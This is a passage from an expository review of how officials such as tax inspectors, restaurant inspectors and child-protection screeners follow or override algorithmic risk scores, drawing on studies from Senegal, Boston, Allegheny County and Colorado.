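The experiment covered full audits and desk audits. In a full audit, a team visits the firm and can keep requesting information for up to a year. Each tax unit chose half of its full audits, and the rest were selected by score. In a desk audit, one inspector checks the firm's returns from the office. Each inspector chose 45% of these, another 45% were selected by score, and the researchers picked the remaining 10% at random.

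Inspectors' pay and promotion prospects did not depend on following the score. Their superiors pressed them to put equal effort into audits selected by the algorithm and audits selected by inspectors, but inspectors could still leave some undone. The algorithm's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than the inspectors' audits, detected 47% less evasion and were less cost-effective. They also did not reduce corruption, which weakens one of the main arguments for taking the choice away from inspectors.

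The estimate of detected evasion has changed considerably between versions. The 2022 draft found no significant difference in the payments that audits led to, and a gap of only four points in how often inspectors started them. In a 2024 abstract, Brockmeyer still reported that both methods detected similar amounts. Bachas and colleagues then put the shortfall at 89% in the first version of their 2025 paper, and later revised it to 47%. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) reran the revised paper's code for the World Bank and reproduced every result in the main text. This makes a calculation error unlikely, but it does not show whether the researchers chose the best methods. Every version reported that inspectors were less likely to carry out the algorithm's audits, so that finding is more secure than the exact shortfall in detected evasion.

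A shortfall in detected evasion can reflect how inspectors used a list as well as which firms were on it. If inspectors carried out 60 of every 100 audits they had chosen and 43 of every 100 the algorithm had chosen, detected evasion per selected firm would be 28% lower for the algorithm's list, even if each completed audit found the same amount. Inspectors could also have worked harder on the cases they had chosen themselves.

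But lack of effort probably isn't the whole explanation. The researchers estimate that even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately. They attribute the result to inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data.

### Knowledge or convenience

Officials may depart from a ranking because they know something it leaves out, or because another case is easier. The two motives are hard to tell apart from the officials' explanations, since "it was too far away" could reflect either. Comparing the case an official chose with the one it displaced can help. If the chosen case does better on something the agency cares about, the official may have had useful knowledge. Senegal's inspectors mostly pass this test, but Boston's mostly fail it, because their picks had fewer violations and were often no closer.

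The quality of the data may explain much of this difference. Boston had about nine years of inspection records, so the city could learn a good deal about a restaurant from even a simple average. In Senegal, the researchers had records from customs, government payments or trading partners for only about 28% of taxpayers. In the 2022 draft, audits chosen by the score were more likely than those chosen by inspectors to uncover evasion among firms with such records, and less likely among firms without them. Later revisions changed the overall results, so this comparison may have changed too. It still suggests that inspectors could sensibly rely more on the score where outside records exist and more on their own judgement elsewhere.

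Inspectors in Senegal also chose firms with 50% to 80% more revenue, according to the same draft. Finding evasion at a large firm usually brings in more money than finding the same rate of evasion at a small one. Preferring large firms therefore makes sense if the goal is to raise tax revenue, but it doesn't depend on knowledge that only inspectors have, so the tax administration could write this preference into the formula.

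Software could also use some of the knowledge that managers think only a person can have. One manager told researchers studying restaurant inspections that places near a baseball stadium need more inspections as the season approaches, and that software might miss this. Today's software would miss it, but a programmer could add the game schedule. Inspectors are harder to replace when they rely on something that nobody records, such as a rumour about a firm or the state of a kitchen seen through a back door.

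The evidence from Senegal is mixed on whether inspectors avoided the algorithm's cases to save work. According to the 2022 draft, inspectors were more reluctant to start these cases when the cases were full audits, which take more work. For some desk audits, the researchers gave inspectors a summary of the main risks and the data behind them. Inspectors were then more likely to start the audit, but they did not find significantly more. Perhaps they had been putting off cases that they would first have to work out for themselves. If so, they were acting more from convenience than from knowledge. But according to Brockmeyer's 2024 abstract, the algorithm's audits were faster and needed fewer staff, so inspectors who simply wanted less work had reason to do more of them. According to the same abstract, the firms' observable characteristics do not explain why inspectors carried out fewer.

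Bad data can mislead a tool as well as limit it, because recorded violations partly depend on who carried out the inspection and when. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* describes research from Harvard Business School which found that inspectors cite fewer violations as the day goes on, and might cite almost 10% more if the schedule had no effect. A ranking based on past counts will understate the risk at a restaurant whose inspections came late in the day. An inspector who knows this has a good reason to depart from the ranking.

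Officials valuing property in Dakar, Senegal, performed worse than a formula. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) attributes this to the officials' limited knowledge, not collusion with owners. According to the World Bank, officials in 48 neighbourhoods valued properties at their own discretion, while officials in another 48 entered the properties' features and let a rule calculate the value. The officials who used their discretion undervalued the wealth of the richest owners. The Dakar result does not contradict the audit result, because a house has visible features that help predict its value, whereas a firm that evades tax tries to hide the evidence.

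An agency can reduce departures made for convenience by including the cost of each case in the ranking. Lacoste and Farooq (2025), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, do this with Pakistani income tax returns. Their method ranks each audit by the revenue it would recover immediately, its effect on the taxpayer's later payments, and the cost of carrying it out. A restaurant inspection department could similarly include travel time in its ranking. Inspectors could then no longer say that the list ignored distance, and managers could more easily interpret the remaining departures.

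### Fraud scores and a limited number of exceptions

Government fraud examiners also work with risk scores. In *Bias in the Loop*, an article on US federal agencies, Ugale (2026) warns that examiners may rely too much on a score or be drawn to familiar kinds of fraud. An examiner who looks for familiar schemes, like the Boston inspector who expects trouble at old chain restaurants, may overlook a new scheme even when the software has flagged it correctly. Ugale argues that agencies should use pilots and audits to check how staff use a tool as well as whether its model is accurate. The article gives reasons to expect these problems but does not measure how common they are.

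Agencies can also limit how many departures an official may make. Some tax agencies already do this crudely by dividing up the audit programme in advance. In Senegal, inspectors could choose only 45% of their desk audits themselves. The 2022 draft cites a 2011 survey in which the UK chose 55% of cases by discretion, 35% by risk score and 10% at random. The random audits are useful because they show how much evasion exists among firms that neither officials nor the risk score would have picked.

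In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) work out how an official should use a fixed number of exceptions over time. In their model, each case offers some gain, possibly zero, from departing from the default. The official should depart only when that gain is at least as large as the value of saving the exception for later.

Suppose a caseworker has one exception left and two cases to decide. Departing from the ranking gains nothing in half of all cases, 4 units in a quarter and 16 in a quarter. An exception saved for the last case is worth 5 units on average (a quarter of 4 plus a quarter of 16), so the caseworker should use it on the current case for a gain of 16 but not for a gain of 4. With three cases to decide, the gain needed to justify using it on the first case rises from 5 to 7.75, because a gain of 16 is more likely to come up later.

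Now suppose that departing gains nothing in half of all cases and 10 in the other half. The average is still 5, but the caseworker should use the exception on the first case that offers 10, since no later case can offer more. Multiplying every gain by 100 would change neither plan, because it would also multiply the value of waiting by 100. Pokharel and colleagues prove more generally that the rate of departures depends on how the gains are distributed, not on how large they are. When a few cases matter far more than the rest, officials should save their exceptions for those cases.

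The researchers compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers assign households to emergency shelter or to scarcer transitional housing. They had to infer the default rule from past assignments, so the records do not show caseworkers rejecting advice on a screen. Caseworkers departed from the inferred rule to place households in a service more often when people leaving it had recently freed up places. Departures were also most common on Mondays and early in the financial year. This fits an official who uses exceptions early, but staffing and the timing of new cases could produce the same pattern. The records also do not show whether a formal limit improves decisions.

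The model assumes that officials can tell how much they would gain by departing from the ranking. Boston's inspectors apparently could not, since the restaurants they preferred had fewer violations than the algorithms' picks. A limit on departures might have helped there by pushing inspectors towards those picks. In Senegal, a stricter limit would have replaced some of the inspectors' choices with worse ones. An agency therefore needs to compare its officials' choices with the algorithm's before it decides how many exceptions to allow.

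A limit would also be hard to enforce when a list is longer than officials can finish. In both field studies, officials could depart from the algorithm's choices without asking for an exception, by leaving some of the cases undone. To limit this, managers would have to compare how many unfinished cases came from each source.

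## Allegheny County: child protection screeners and a default they can override

Restaurant and tax inspectors could depart from an algorithm's choice by never getting to it. Staff at Allegheny County's child abuse hotline can't do this, because every report needs a decision. The county, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. If a family's risk score is high enough, the tool selects "screen in" by default, and the report goes to an investigator unless a supervisor agrees to close it. For at least the first year and a half, a fault made the tool display some wrong scores, which let researchers see whether staff would follow them.

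### Three screens and two defaults

Pennsylvania law requires an investigation whenever a report alleges abuse as the law defines it, whatever the score. The hotline's call screeners have discretion only over the other reports, which mostly concern neglect. These discretionary reports made up 85% of those studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026).

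*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that a call takes 25 to 35 minutes, including the write-up. The screener questions the caller, looks up the family in the county's records, runs the tool and sends a recommendation to a supervisor, who makes the final decision.

The original tool predicted both removal from home and another call about the same child. Later versions predict only removal because, as the Allegheny County Department of Human Services explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a high score for another call could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. The score now estimates how likely a judge is to order a child's removal within two years of the report, and it does not use race as an input.

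In 2024, a screener who ran the tool saw one of three screens.

| Screen | When it appeared | Default | What a different decision required |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk protocol, no number | Score of 18 to 20 and a child under 16 | Screen in | A supervisor's explicit approval |
| Low-risk protocol, no number | Score of 1 to 12 and every child aged 7 or over | Screen out | No special approval |
| A number from 1 to 20 | All other calls | None | Not applicable |

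The defaults make it harder to close a high-risk call than to investigate a low-risk one. But supervisors review every recommendation, so overriding the high-risk default may take less extra effort than it seems. In the early years this default was labeled a "mandatory screen-in" on screen, but supervisors could override it at their discretion if they documented their reasons.

The low-risk protocol began in November 2018 and at first covered only about 4% of calls. The county widened it in October 2019 by raising the maximum score to 12 and lowering the minimum age from 12 to 7. Most research on overrides uses earlier data, so it covers the default to investigate much more fully than the default to close.

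Investigators never see the score, and they work in different offices from the screeners. Their later decision to offer services to a family is therefore a check on whether the call deserved an investigation. The check is only partly independent, because the same family history that raised the score can also influence investigators.

### How decisions changed after 2016

Before the tool, screeners could search the county's records but had little guidance on how to use them, and managers couldn't tell whether screeners had checked them. According to the county's summary, screeners investigated almost half of the calls the tool would have scored as lowest-risk and closed a quarter of those it would have scored as highest-risk.

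In a 2022 version of their study, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the county began using the tool. The share of calls that staff investigated rose from 65% to 77% among those that scored high enough for the mandatory flag, and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest. The researchers found no similar shift between 2015 and the first seven months of 2016, so an existing trend probably doesn't explain the change.

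The default may explain part of the rise, but it can't account for all of it. Once the researchers separated the flag's effect from the score's, an extra point on the score influenced decisions about as much after the tool arrived as before, although its influence may have grown among high scores. But the software fault often hid the flag, and staff investigated calls that should have had one at about the same rate whether or not it appeared. Most of the calls with a hidden flag still displayed fairly high scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the tool may also have led screeners to pay more attention to families' histories.

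It is less clear that the new mix of investigations was better. The share of investigations that led the county to offer services rose from 14% to 17%, and the share that reopened an earlier case rose from 11% to 16%. However, the county's summary also describes an evaluation by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, which found that the rate at which investigators opened cases fell by 20%. Cases fell by a similar proportion among abuse reports that the tool could not affect, so something else may have caused the fall. The county calls the evidence on this outcome inconclusive.

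Rittenhouse and colleagues report a more favourable result, measuring errors by whether children were later removed from home. After the county adopted the tool, staff closed fewer calls about children who were later removed and investigated fewer calls that did not lead to a removal. This measure treats removal, which is also the outcome the tool predicts, as the sign that a child was in danger. It would not count a family that needed help but kept its children.

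### When the screen showed the wrong score

The fault made some database searches return zero. For example, the software could count no earlier child welfare cases for a parent who had several. The displayed score was usually right or nearly right, and when it was wrong it was usually too low. Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could see the correct records in the county's database. Cheng and Chouldechova say the fault ended in February 2019, while another team treats displayed scores as correct from the end of 2017.

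This created a natural experiment, meaning an accident that changes conditions for some cases but not others. The researchers recalculated the scores with the correct data. They could then compare calls that had displayed the same score, separating those where it was correct from those where it was too low. If screeners had followed only the displayed score, they would have investigated both groups at the same rate.

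In the first version of the study, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among calls with displayed scores between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose scores were too low, but only about 30% of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, because among the families investigated in this range, more than half of those whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. Even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low, calls that should have had the mandatory flag were still investigated at the usual rate.

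Staff were less likely to correct for scores that were too high than for scores that were too low. Except in the highest band, they generally investigated as often when the displayed score was too high as when the same score was correct. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest this may be because staff worry more about missing a child in danger than about an unnecessary investigation, and because overestimates may be harder to recognise.

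The clearest hint of automation bias comes from calls that displayed the mandatory flag by mistake. The 2020 version of the study reports that staff investigated 66% of all flagged calls and 57% of those flagged by mistake, so they recognised some of the mistakes but still investigated more than half of the mistakenly flagged calls.

The 2022 version made a more useful comparison, between mistakenly flagged calls and unflagged calls with similar correct scores. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for the mistakenly flagged calls, and the investigations that followed were less likely to lead to services. But only 41 calls were mistakenly flagged, and neither result met the researchers' standard for statistical significance. The need for a supervisor's approval may have caused some unnecessary investigations, but the sample is too small to show how many.

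The fault was not random. It could turn a long record into an empty one but had nothing to remove from a family without a record, so scores that were too low probably belonged to families with more history. The researchers could partly predict the errors from other facts about the case. The calls that were scored too low may have sounded more worrying, in which case even a screener who never looked at the score would have investigated them more often. The results show that staff did not blindly follow the score, but they do not show that staff noticed it was wrong.

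De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that access to the original records and earlier training in making decisions without a score both helped. The tool also gave no reasons for its scores. If it had listed the inputs, screeners might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have assumed the list was complete and stopped checking the records.

### Senior and newer screeners

Cheng and Chouldechova tested whether training without the tool made a difference. They divided 76 screeners into 11 senior staff who had worked at the hotline before the tool, 16 newer staff who started afterwards, and 49 temporary staff. Their data covered 28,736 calls from December 2016 to December 2019.

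Newer screeners followed the score slightly more closely than senior ones. When two calls had the same recorded characteristics, each extra point on the displayed score raised the chance of an investigation by about 1.1 percentage points for newer screeners and 0.8 for senior ones. From the lowest score to the highest, the chance rose by about 21 percentage points for newer screeners and 15 for senior ones.

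Senior screeners also investigated more calls at every score. At an average score of 13, the estimates imply that they investigated similar calls about 6 percentage points more often than newer staff did. Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced screeners, which might explain part of the gap. The groups' calls had almost the same average score, but a score can't reflect everything that makes a case complex.

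Temporary staff were also inexperienced, but they followed the score about as loosely as senior staff did, so inexperience alone doesn't seem to explain why people relied on it. Temporary staff may have used the tool too rarely to learn to rely on it.

Senior screeners also did not seem better at dealing with wrong scores. Among calls without a displayed flag, those with scores that were too low were 14 to 15 percentage points more likely to be investigated, in all three groups. This counts against the idea that screeners needed experience from before the tool to correct its errors. That is reassuring for an agency with high staff turnover, but newer screeners could still learn from senior colleagues, and supervisors reviewed everyone's recommendations.

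### How often staff overrode the flag, and why

Estimates of how often supervisors overrode the mandatory flag range from about a fifth to over a third. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) report that supervisors closed the calls of 21% of flagged children. An earlier study that the county cites puts the figure at about a quarter. The rate works out to 34% from De-Arteaga and colleagues' 2020 figures and 37% from Cheng and Chouldechova's.

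These studies measure slightly different things. Some count children and others count calls, so a call about four siblings can count once or four times. Some use the flag that staff saw, while Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues use the flag that staff should have seen. The 21% figure comes from data that the county later advised against using.

All these overrides were downward, because the flag could only recommend an investigation. To study departures in both directions, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues imagined a rule that would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more, the range that the screen labelled "high risk". Their figures for Black children imply that staff departed from this rule a little over a third of the time. For about 22% of these children, staff closed the call when the rule would have investigated, and for about 13% they investigated when the rule would have closed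 the call. These are disagreements with a hypothetical rule, not formal overrides, because scores of 15 to 17 did not set a default.

The team visited the hotline in July 2021 to watch and interview nine screeners and four supervisors. In a blog post on the research, GroupLens (2022), a University of Minnesota research lab, describes a worker who looked at criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. The worker said a prison term ten years earlier "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The tool used criminal history to predict whether a child would be removed from home over the next two years, but this worker wanted to know about the child's situation now.

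Screeners could therefore accept that a prediction was right and still override it. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) also found that screeners' goals differed from what the tool was designed to do. According to the county's summary of that study, screeners used the details of an allegation to work out what had probably happened, then decided whether to rely on the score.

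Screeners also gave Kawakami and colleagues reasons for following the tool that had less to do with the child. They felt pressure to follow it, or did not want the extra work of disagreeing with it. This suggests that they sometimes agreed with the tool because disagreeing took more effort, as we would expect with a default. They did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them, and some ran it again with slightly different information to see how the score changed.

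Screeners also rarely learned what happened to a family after a decision, whether or not they had recommended an investigation. A screener who wrongly closed high-risk calls might never find out, except in the very rare cases when a child died or nearly died. Even a screener with good reasons for an override had little chance to learn how often those reasons were right.

### Race: two different comparisons

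About half of the reports to the county's child protection system involve a Black child, while 13.5% of county residents are Black. Researchers have asked whether staff decisions were more racially equal than decisions based on the score alone would have been. They have also asked whether staff decisions became more equal after the county began using the tool, which can have a different answer.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues first estimated that using the score alone, by investigating every child who scored 15 or more, would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between Black and white children, while staff using the tool produced a gap of 9. After the county supplied corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated all the calculations in an *Extended Analysis*.

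| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone, cut-off of 15 | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

By departing from the score, staff kept the gap much smaller than the imagined rule would have made it. But the gap was almost the same as before the county had a tool, so the 10.8-point difference between the last two rows doesn't show that staff using the tool produced much more equal results than staff alone.

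Under the imagined rule, staff would also have investigated about 59% of these children, compared with the 47% they did investigate. The 2022 version of De-Arteaga and colleagues' study avoids this mismatch by using the score to select the same number of calls as staff did. Staff following the score alone would have investigated 66% of calls involving a Black child and 51% of the others, a gap of 15 points. Their actual decisions had a gap of 9 points both before and after the tool arrived. Following the score alone therefore still looks less equal, but by less than the table suggests.

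De-Arteaga and colleagues found that a higher score had about the same effect on staff's decisions whatever the child's race. This is evidence against selective adherence by race, in which staff would have narrowed the gap by treating the score differently for Black families. Staff also used other information, which probably differed less by race than the score did, so they could have narrowed the gap without intending to.

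Stapleton and colleagues also withdrew a conclusion about accuracy. The original data suggested that the score alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, while staff were right for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the score and 50.4% for staff. Both are imperfect measures of accuracy, because an investigation makes removal more likely and so affects whether the decision counts as correct. The researchers now say they can't tell from the data which was more accurate.

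Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions before and after the county adopted the tool, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before adoption, staff were about 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child. They estimate that the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. Among reports with the same score, the gap was about 6 points, and the tool reduced it by 3.1.

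The tool could narrow the racial gap in investigations, even though its scores alone would widen it, because staff had been investigating high-scoring white families less often than high-scoring Black families. Suppose that, before the tool, staff investigated 80% of Black children and 65% of white children with scores of 18 or more, and that the default raises both figures to 85%. In the corrected data, 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children scored this high. The change would therefore reduce the overall gap by about 2.5 percentage points, even though it leads to more investigations in both groups.

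The actual change was also concentrated among high scores. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024), an earlier draft of the same paper, estimates that the gap in this range fell by 6 points and stayed lower. The overall gap fell in 2016 but then partly rebounded. The draft also finds that screeners became more alike, with fewer showing a very large difference between Black and white families.

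The gap in removals from home within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or roughly half. To check whether some wider change in the county was responsible, the researchers used a comparison group of abuse reports that must go to an investigator. The result was similar, although statistically weak in the 2024 draft.

It is unclear how much the tool contributed to the narrower gap in investigations. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no change in that gap, and the corrected data in the table show very little. Their "before" periods began in 2015, while Rittenhouse and colleagues' began in 2010. If the gap had already started to narrow by 2015, some of the improvement measured against the longer baseline could predate the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues looked for such a trend and did not find one. Two of the three researchers disclose that the county had hired them to build the tool, although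 it did not commission the paper.

Cheng and Chouldechova found that, among calls with the same displayed score, staff investigated those involving Black children 3.5 percentage points more often than those involving white children. The difference almost disappeared once they accounted for the scoring fault, which had made scores too low more often for Black children. Staff may therefore have been responding sensibly to higher risk rather than treating children at the same risk unequally. The researchers caution that if the historical records reflect racial bias, accounting for those records can hide some of the effect of race.

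### Objections to the tool's design

Even if staff use a score well, its designers may have chosen the wrong things to measure. In 2023 Gerchick and colleagues, from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, published an audit of the tool's design choices. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes their objection that a record of using public programmes may mainly indicate poverty. A parent who uses a publicly funded drug clinic leaves a record the tool can use, whereas a parent who pays for private treatment may not. The score could then bring poor families more scrutiny instead of more help.

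The tool's creators argue that using such data may be justified if it makes predictions more accurate. Gerchick and colleagues reply that this is a value judgement that people could reasonably reject. A family might accept a slightly less accurate tool if seeking help would not later count against them. The county had already stopped using public assistance records as an input in November 2018, but it kept other public records. The tool has reportedly faced legal scrutiny over its use of disability information.

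Showing the highest score in a household also affects families unequally. Suppose each child has a 15% chance of scoring 18 or more. A family with one child then has a 15% chance of triggering the high-risk default, but a family with three has a 39% chance if the children's scores are independent. Siblings share much of their data, so the real difference is smaller. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that reports involving Black children tend to include more children, so this rule probably puts Black families under the default more often.

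Critics also object to how the county consulted the public. It held six meetings about the project, according to documents quoted in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026). But the outside participants named in the county's process evaluation were service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge, not parents the county had investigated. At community meetings, presenters stressed that the tool used only data the county already held, which addressed concerns about collecting data but not whether the county should use it to predict which families would lose their children.

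The county's 2024 summary does not discuss the audit, but it replies to many similar concerns. The county argues that the tool should fairly be compared with unaided screeners, who were inconsistent, or with the checklists that many other agencies use. It cites Rittenhouse and colleagues' work as evidence that the tool reduces racial disparities, along with a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado. It also says that the objections parents and social workers raised in a separate study did not appear justified. The county's reply is strongest on racial gaps in decisions, but evidence that those gaps have narrowed does not settle whether a family's use of public services should raise its score.

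The county was still using the tool in April 2024, and Rittenhouse and colleagues' 2026 paper describes its defaults in the present tense, but this doesn't show whether the county has changed the tool since 2024. The main studies of overrides cover 2016 to 2019, when many screeners had learned the job without a score and the low-risk default was new or did not yet exist. In 2024 the county planned to teach new screeners how the tool works and tell them when their overrides seemed to improve or weaken decisions. To judge overrides fairly, it will need to track outcomes for the families whose calls it closed as well as those it investigated.

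## Douglas County: a risk score shown after the team has discussed the case

Douglas County, a wealthy suburb of Denver, Colorado, began using a risk score for reports of child abuse and neglect in February 2019. The research centre that built Allegheny County's tool also built this one, but in Douglas County a high score does not set a default. Staff also see the score later, after they have discussed the report and reached a preliminary decision. Researchers obtained recordings of these meetings, so we know what staff said when the score conflicted with their decision.

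### A decision first, then a score

*Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure the tool had to fit into. Two or three teams meet each morning to go through the previous day's reports. Each team has at least one supervisor and two caseworkers, and its members change daily. They look up the family's history, read the report and discuss whether to investigate before they open the risk score. The team's supervisor approves the final decision, and a second supervisor reviews any decision to screen out a child under six.

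Like Allegheny County's score, Douglas County's runs from 1 to 20 and predicts removal from home within two years. At the time researchers recorded the meetings, children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and those with a score of 20 had a 35% chance. The model uses 460 items from child welfare and public benefits records but nothing from the new report. The score comes with no recommended action, and staff may investigate a low-scoring report or close a high-scoring one. However, managers planned to review cases in which a team wanted to screen out a high-scoring child.

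The county considered showing the score before the team's discussion, which might have saved time and let staff see it before they had a decision to defend. But some people worried that teams would see a high number and investigate without further thought. In the first part of a four-week test, teams saw the score before their discussion, and in the later part they saw it afterward. The county then chose to show it last. The test gathered staff's opinions, so it doesn't show which order leads to better decisions.

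Staff had three hours of training, mostly on when and how to use the score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) report that someone in the room could usually explain what a score meant, but that staff knew little about how the model produced it. Some admitted they had not read the training materials or did not know which records the model used. Several assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score. Staff could see those records, but the model did not use them.

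### What staff said about the score

The county filmed 52 meetings, and 41 of the recordings were usable. They cover 207 reports, which took about 12 minutes each on average. Only some of the teams could open the score, because the county was running a randomised trial at the time.

When the score agreed with the decision the team had already made, staff welcomed it and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned such a score.

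Staff had little use for scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me. I don't know what that means." Another team was unsure whether to investigate, opened the score, saw an 8 and found it no help. Yet an 8 meant that fewer than one in twenty such children would be removed from home, which is useful to know even if it doesn't settle the decision. The screen also showed the chance of removal at each score, but staff discussed only the number from 1 to 20, and on that scale an 8 looks like a middling risk.

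Staff talked most about scores that surprised them, and usually looked for faults in the tool instead of reconsidering their decision. They argued it gave too much weight to a family's past or to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, and left out things they had just read. One team screened out a report with a score of 19 because the earlier concerns were old and the county had already investigated them. In another case, staff thought the score reflected allegations against a biological parent, although the child was staying overnight with a step-parent.

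Some of these explanations were correct. The model did not use the new report, so its score could not reflect a fresh injury. Others were guesses, and anyone who attributed a high score to a parent's criminal record was wrong. The screen showed no reasons for the score, so staff could not easily check their explanations.

The score changed only two decisions, both towards investigation. In one, a team had decided to screen out an unclear allegation of physical abuse, but a score of 16 led a caseworker to argue that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted the colleagues handling that case and proposed investigating both reports together.

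Staff knew that researchers would study the recordings, so they may have taken more care to justify their decisions aloud. The recordings also can't show whether a surprising score affected how someone judged the next family.

### Why finding no association proves little

Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether teams investigated high-scoring reports more often than low-scoring ones. They used a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an investigation change with each extra point on the score. The coefficient was −0.02 (standard error 0.04), which was not significant. They took this to confirm that the scores rarely led staff to reconsider.

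The paper does not give the number of reports in this regression. It is at most 207, and smaller if the researchers left out teams that did not see a score, as they probably did. With so few reports, the margin of error is wide, from roughly −0.10 to 0.06 per point. The odds of an investigation at a score of 20 could be anywhere from 85% lower than at a score of 1 to three times as high. If teams investigated half of the reports with mid-range scores, the upper limit would mean investigation rates of 36% at the lowest score and 64% at the highest. The Douglas sample is therefore too small to rule out an influence as large as Allegheny County's 15 to 21 percentage points.

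Even a large sample would not show whether the score influenced decisions, because it could do so without producing an association between the two. Suppose that teams without the score investigate 50% of low-scoring reports but only 40% of high-scoring ones, because many high-scoring families already have an open case. If seeing the score leads teams to investigate 50% of high-scoring reports too, its effect removes the association. An association can also appear when the score has little effect. In the university admissions experiment, decisions were positively associated with a score that had little measurable effect on them.

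The county's randomised trial avoided both problems by comparing teams with and without the score for a year, according to *Douglas County Decision Aid*, a page by the tool's developers at the Centre for Social Data Analytics. Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, who also co-wrote the transcript study, published the results in 2025. The transcript study reports that, in screening, teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to close low-risk ones. The two changed decisions in the recordings fit this pattern, and the regression could easily have missed an effect this small.

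The Douglas trial provides much less evidence on whether children were better off. Grimon and Mills (2025) note in *Better Together?* that the trial found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but had too little statistical power to detect effects on later outcomes. The pandemic disrupted the trial, and the county had randomly assigned teams each day rather than families, so a family reported twice could have its first report decided without the score and its second with it.

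### A trial that followed children to hospital

Grimon and Mills ran their own trial in another large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five used a similar score from the same developers. The researchers randomly chose which households' scores the teams could open, and a household stayed in the same group if it was reported again. Teams did not have to use the score, but they recorded it in their notes for at least 73% of cases where it was available.

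The timing differed from Douglas County's. Someone read the report aloud, then opened the score, and the team deliberated afterwards until everyone agreed.

The trial covered 4,681 children. Teams investigated about 30% of reports. Having the score did not significantly change that rate, and it did not make teams more likely to investigate children with high scores. Grimon and Mills then used statewide hospital records to see what happened to the children, starting 30 days after the report. In the table, the p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the score had no effect.

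| Type of hospital visit | Average per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admission | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

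All six estimates are reductions, but none has a p-value below 0.05, the usual standard. The estimates are also not independent, because one visit can count in several rows. For injuries, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%.

When the researchers combined all six measures into an index of harm, children whose teams had the score did better by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046. They had chosen the six measures in advance, but not this way of combining them. Counting the visits in any of the six categories instead gave a p-value of 0.100. The score had no detectable effect on removals from home or on further reports to the county.

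A 21% fall in injuries is also surprisingly large given that the number of investigations did not change. Suppose that, among every 100 children, the score led teams to investigate five they would otherwise have screened out, and to screen out five others who came to no harm as a result. A 21% fall means about 3.4 fewer injury admissions per 100 children, so each of the five newly investigated children would have to avoid about 0.7 admissions, four times the average child's total. This is possible because a few children had a great many hospital visits, but the true effect is probably smaller than 21%.

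The results have also changed between versions. In an abstract for a 2024 American Economic Association conference session, *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services*, Grimon and Mills put the fall in injuries at 32% and reported that teams with the score investigated fewer high-risk children and more low-risk ones. They later found that the odd pattern in investigations came from 544 children whose cases had gone to overflow meetings where nobody used the tool, and they now leave those children out.

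### Whether a score can help staff who don't follow it

If the score did reduce harm, it must have done something other than send investigators to the highest-scoring families. Grimon and Mills argue that it helped teams choose better among families with similar scores. Children whom teams screened out with the score later suffered less harm than those whom teams screened out without it, by 0.06 standard deviations, though this result is statistically weak. The difference in injuries is harder to dismiss. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it did not. The investigators did not see the score themselves, so it is unlikely to have made them search harder.

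The teams' notes suggest how this might have happened. When teams saw the score, they were about four percentage points more likely to use words about timing, such as "new" or "prior", and about four points more likely to mention siblings or custody. Almost all the benefits were in complex cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. A high score might lead a team to ask what had changed since the last investigation, and the answer could be a reason to investigate or not to. The score also summarises a long record, which could leave the team more time to think about the new allegation.

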